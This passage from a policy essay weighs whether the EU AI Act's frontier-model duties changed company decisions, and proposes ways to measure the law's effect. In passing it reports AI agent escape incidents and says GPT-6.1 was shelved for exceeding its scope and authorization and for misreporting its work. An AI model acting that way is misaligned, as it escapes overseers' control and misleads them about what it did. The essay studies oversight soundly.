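| Late September | Pauses training of its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| October and November | Resumes training without internet access and releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Asks OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents |

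The August pause described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* came before the first formal requests (dated by Mätzler), so it can't have been a response to them, though it could have been a response to the Commission's new powers. Sources disagree about when the Commission asked about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* places the questions in October, while ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates a set of specific questions to 6 November. Both dates are after the decision to shelve GPT-6.1.

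OpenAI said it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) reported that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. In November OpenAI said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet "our safety standards". These explanations mention the company's standards but no legal duty.

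If a company's announcement doesn't mention the law, that is only weak evidence that the law played no part. The company might avoid mentioning a duty for fear of seeming to admit a breach. For example, if a company influenced by the law would leave it out 70% of the time, and an uninfluenced company 95% of the time, someone who started with even odds should end up only 58% confident that the law had no influence.

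The Code gave OpenAI a reason to shelve GPT-6.1, since a compliant provider would have done so if it had judged the risk unacceptable. But OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework gave it a similar reason, and the company had just suffered a very public failure at Hugging Face. It was also raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Any of these might have been enough on its own. OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 model for months in 2019, when no such law existed.

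The law is a more plausible cause of the shelved release than of the pauses in training. GPT-6.1 would have come under Article 55 as soon as OpenAI put it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) report disagreement over whether the law covers models still in testing. The Act exempts some research activities, though Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company might still train more carefully because it is unsure what the law requires.

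Internal records could show more clearly than public statements whether the law changed the companies' decisions. If minutes from September showed that OpenAI's leaders wanted to release GPT-6.1 and changed their minds because of the Code, the law would deserve much of the credit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked both companies how they changed their safety practices after the incidents. The answers should be useful, but a company writing to its regulator has an incentive to describe its decisions as compliance.

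Even if the law deserves full credit for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1, it may have reduced risk only slightly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than two months later, so the benefit would be any harm GPT-6.1 would have done in those weeks, plus any lasting difference in safety between the two models.

### Planning rules in other industries

Regulators in other fields have also required companies to plan for risks without specifying the result they must achieve. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compared this approach with telling companies which technology to use and with limiting the harm they may cause. They argued that planning duties make most sense when companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and the regulator can't easily measure the harm. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. But a regulator who can't measure the harm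 will also have trouble finding out whether the planning reduced it.

Fourteen American states required factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and to write plans for using or releasing less, but most of these laws did not require factories to carry out the plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws, allowing for other differences between them. The laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30%, but the effect seemed to fade after about six years. Managers may have run out of cheap improvements.

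This is the best evidence that a duty to plan can change results, because the states without planning laws provided a comparison group. Frontier AI has no equivalent of those states, and no quantity as easy to record as pounds of chemicals released. Even reported releases could overstate the improvement, since Bennear estimated in a later paper that up to 40% of their fall in Massachusetts might come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold. Risk from AI could similarly appear to fall if users switched to models below the EU's computing threshold.

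Food-safety rules have weaker evidence behind them. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to identify the steps where contamination could occur and to monitor them. In the rule's first year at large plants, inspectors found salmonella on about 11% of broiler chickens, compared with 20% in earlier surveys. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that salmonella infections in the areas it monitored fell 15% between 1996 and 2001, and campylobacter infections 27%.

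These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in farming or cooking could explain part of the fall. The same rule also set limits for salmonella, and government inspectors tested for it, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the plans would have achieved without the limits. Article 55 resembles the rule's planning requirement but has no equivalent of the salmonella limits.

Bank stress tests are closer to AI evaluations because they estimate losses from events that may never happen. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest banks against a severe recession and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. By early 2017, large banks' best-quality capital had risen from 5.5% to 12.5% of their risk-weighted assets, though stricter capital rules also contributed.

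Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman (2018) compared stress-tested banks with untested ones and found that the tested banks cut lending, especially to riskier borrowers. But some of the risk moved to other lenders. Kristle Cortés and colleagues, in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020), found that tested banks withdrew from risky markets while smaller banks took a larger share, and total credit didn't fall. Risk also moves in this way when attackers switch to open models.

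The American regulators had advantages that the AI Office lacks. They wrote the scenarios, ran their own models and could stop a bank from paying dividends if it failed the test. They also had decades of data on loan losses. Experience in all three fields makes it reasonable to expect that the AI duties will change something, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect. For example, we can't infer from a 30% cut in chemical releases whether or how much the AI duties will reduce the risk of a pandemic.

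### The dispute over the duties

Critics expect companies to satisfy the rules on paper. A provider can hire lawyers to write a thorough framework while its engineers work much as before. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers' wide discretion and industry's role in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents. It also argues that the Act treats a model as a fixed product with stable risks, which poorly describes agents that act and adapt on their own.

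In a study described in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that the Code turns large companies into "co-stewards" of their own regulation. The companies supply much of the expertise and infrastructure that regulators rely on, which makes it harder for public authorities to overrule them.

Measurement can also draw effort away from unmeasured risks, because a safety team that has to document four specified risks every six months has less time to look for others. SaferAI found that none of the 12 companies had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and all scored 10% or less on this criterion. The duties may not have caused this gap, since some of the frameworks predate them, but the required paperwork could make it worse. The Code also calls for providers to look for other risks, so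 a critic would need evidence that they now do this less carefully than before.

The duties also take up skilled people's time with tests, audits and reports, and a delayed model can't help its users. Even without proving that the duties do harm, critics can argue that a law imposing these burdens should have a demonstrated benefit, and that nobody has yet identified a catastrophe, or even a serious incident, that this law prevented.

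Defenders reply that waiting for such proof would be reckless when the harm could be irreversible. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred. If the duties cost 500 million euros a year and a catastrophe would do a trillion euros of damage, they would pay for themselves by lowering its annual probability by 0.05 percentage points. In the expert forecasts described earlier, capable language models raised the annual risk of a large epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, so the duties would break even by removing about 4% of that increase.

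A reduction that small would also be impossible to detect, so the same calculation could justify almost any rule with a moderate cost. Precaution is a good reason to adopt cheap duties before anyone knows whether they work, but a weaker reason to keep adding expensive ones without trying to find out.

Some evidence already supports the defenders' case about information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed to reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports. But according to ECO, she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Critics will question the purpose of the reports if the regulator still learns of some cases from the press. Defenders can answer that the regulator can now demand the missing details.

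The remaining argument for the duties is that they should improve testing over time. Christoph describes evaluation, documentation and incident reporting as one process, in which providers make claims about risk, others can check them, and incidents reveal which claims were wrong. So far this is a plan, not evidence that the duties reduce risk. The AI Office could provide such evidence by identifying a test that providers changed because of an incident at another company, and showing that the new test caught a problem.

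The two camps agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In an open letter that Uuk describes, groups that want stronger enforcement complain that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results. Critics could agree that these claims need verifying and still doubt that the EU can hire enough experts to check them.

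### Designs that could measure the effect

The AI Office could make it easier to tell whether the law has reduced risk by choosing its measures before it knows the results. For example, it might announce in January that it will judge the next two years by the hours needed to jailbreak each covered model and the share of planted faults that providers' monitors find. It would also fix the testers' skill, budget and access. Neither providers nor the Office could then pick whichever measure had improved.

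Evidence from medicine gives some support for registering measures in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers began to register their main measure in advance, 17 reported a significant benefit. Only 2 of the 25 published later did. This is itself a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests how much better results can look when researchers are free to choose their measure. Christoph proposes a shared reporting template that gives the model version, evaluators' access, elicitation methods and statistics for each test, which would make registered measures comparable between companies.

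Providers still have an incentive to train for the test when measures are registered. The regulator can limit this by keeping some tests secret and running them itself. If a provider's score on a public safety test rises by 20 points and its score on an equally difficult secret test rises by 5, most of the public gain probably reflects familiarity with the test. The regulator would have to keep replacing secret questions, because each use exposes them to the provider's systems, but leave some unchanged to compare scores from year to year. Even secret tests can become predictable. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala (2015) found that the results of American bank stress tests had become easier to predict from earlier rounds.

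Attackers improve along with defences, so a raw trend in how long it takes to jailbreak models reflects both. To measure the attackers' improvement separately, a provider could keep a copy of an old model with its old safeguards and let testers attack it again a year later.

| Safeguards from | Testers' methods from | Hours to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2026 | 10 |
| 2026 | 2027 | 4 |
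| 2027 | 2027 | 12 |

Against the same 2027 methods, the new safeguards last three times as long as the old ones, although the raw trend, from 10 hours to 12, looks like a small improvement. The provider would have to store the old system securely and pay to run it, but this seems a modest cost for a much clearer result.

None of these measures separates the law's effect from what companies would have done anyway. To separate the two, the regulator needs to choose at random which cases it treats differently, and audits are a practical place to start. The AI Office could give every provider a basic audit and choose some by lottery for a deeper one.

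Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the people who audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system in an experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

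The AI Office oversees far fewer companies, but it could randomly assign deeper audits separately for each company and risk. Ten providers, four specified risks and two six-month periods would give 80 cases, 40 of which would get the deeper audit. Suppose researchers check one known fault in each case, and providers normally leave half of such faults unrepaired after six months. The experiment would then have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the effect if deeper audits cut that share to a quarter, but only about a one-in-seven chance if they cut it to 40%.

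The real chances would be lower, because cases at the same company are not independent. A provider that expects a deep audit of its cyber safeguards may also improve its biological ones, which would hide part of the benefit. Running the lottery for several years and checking many faults in each case would help. The result would measure what deeper audits add to the existing rules, but not the effect of the rules themselves. To estimate that effect, legislators could phase in a future duty in random order, so that for a few months some providers had to comply and others did not.
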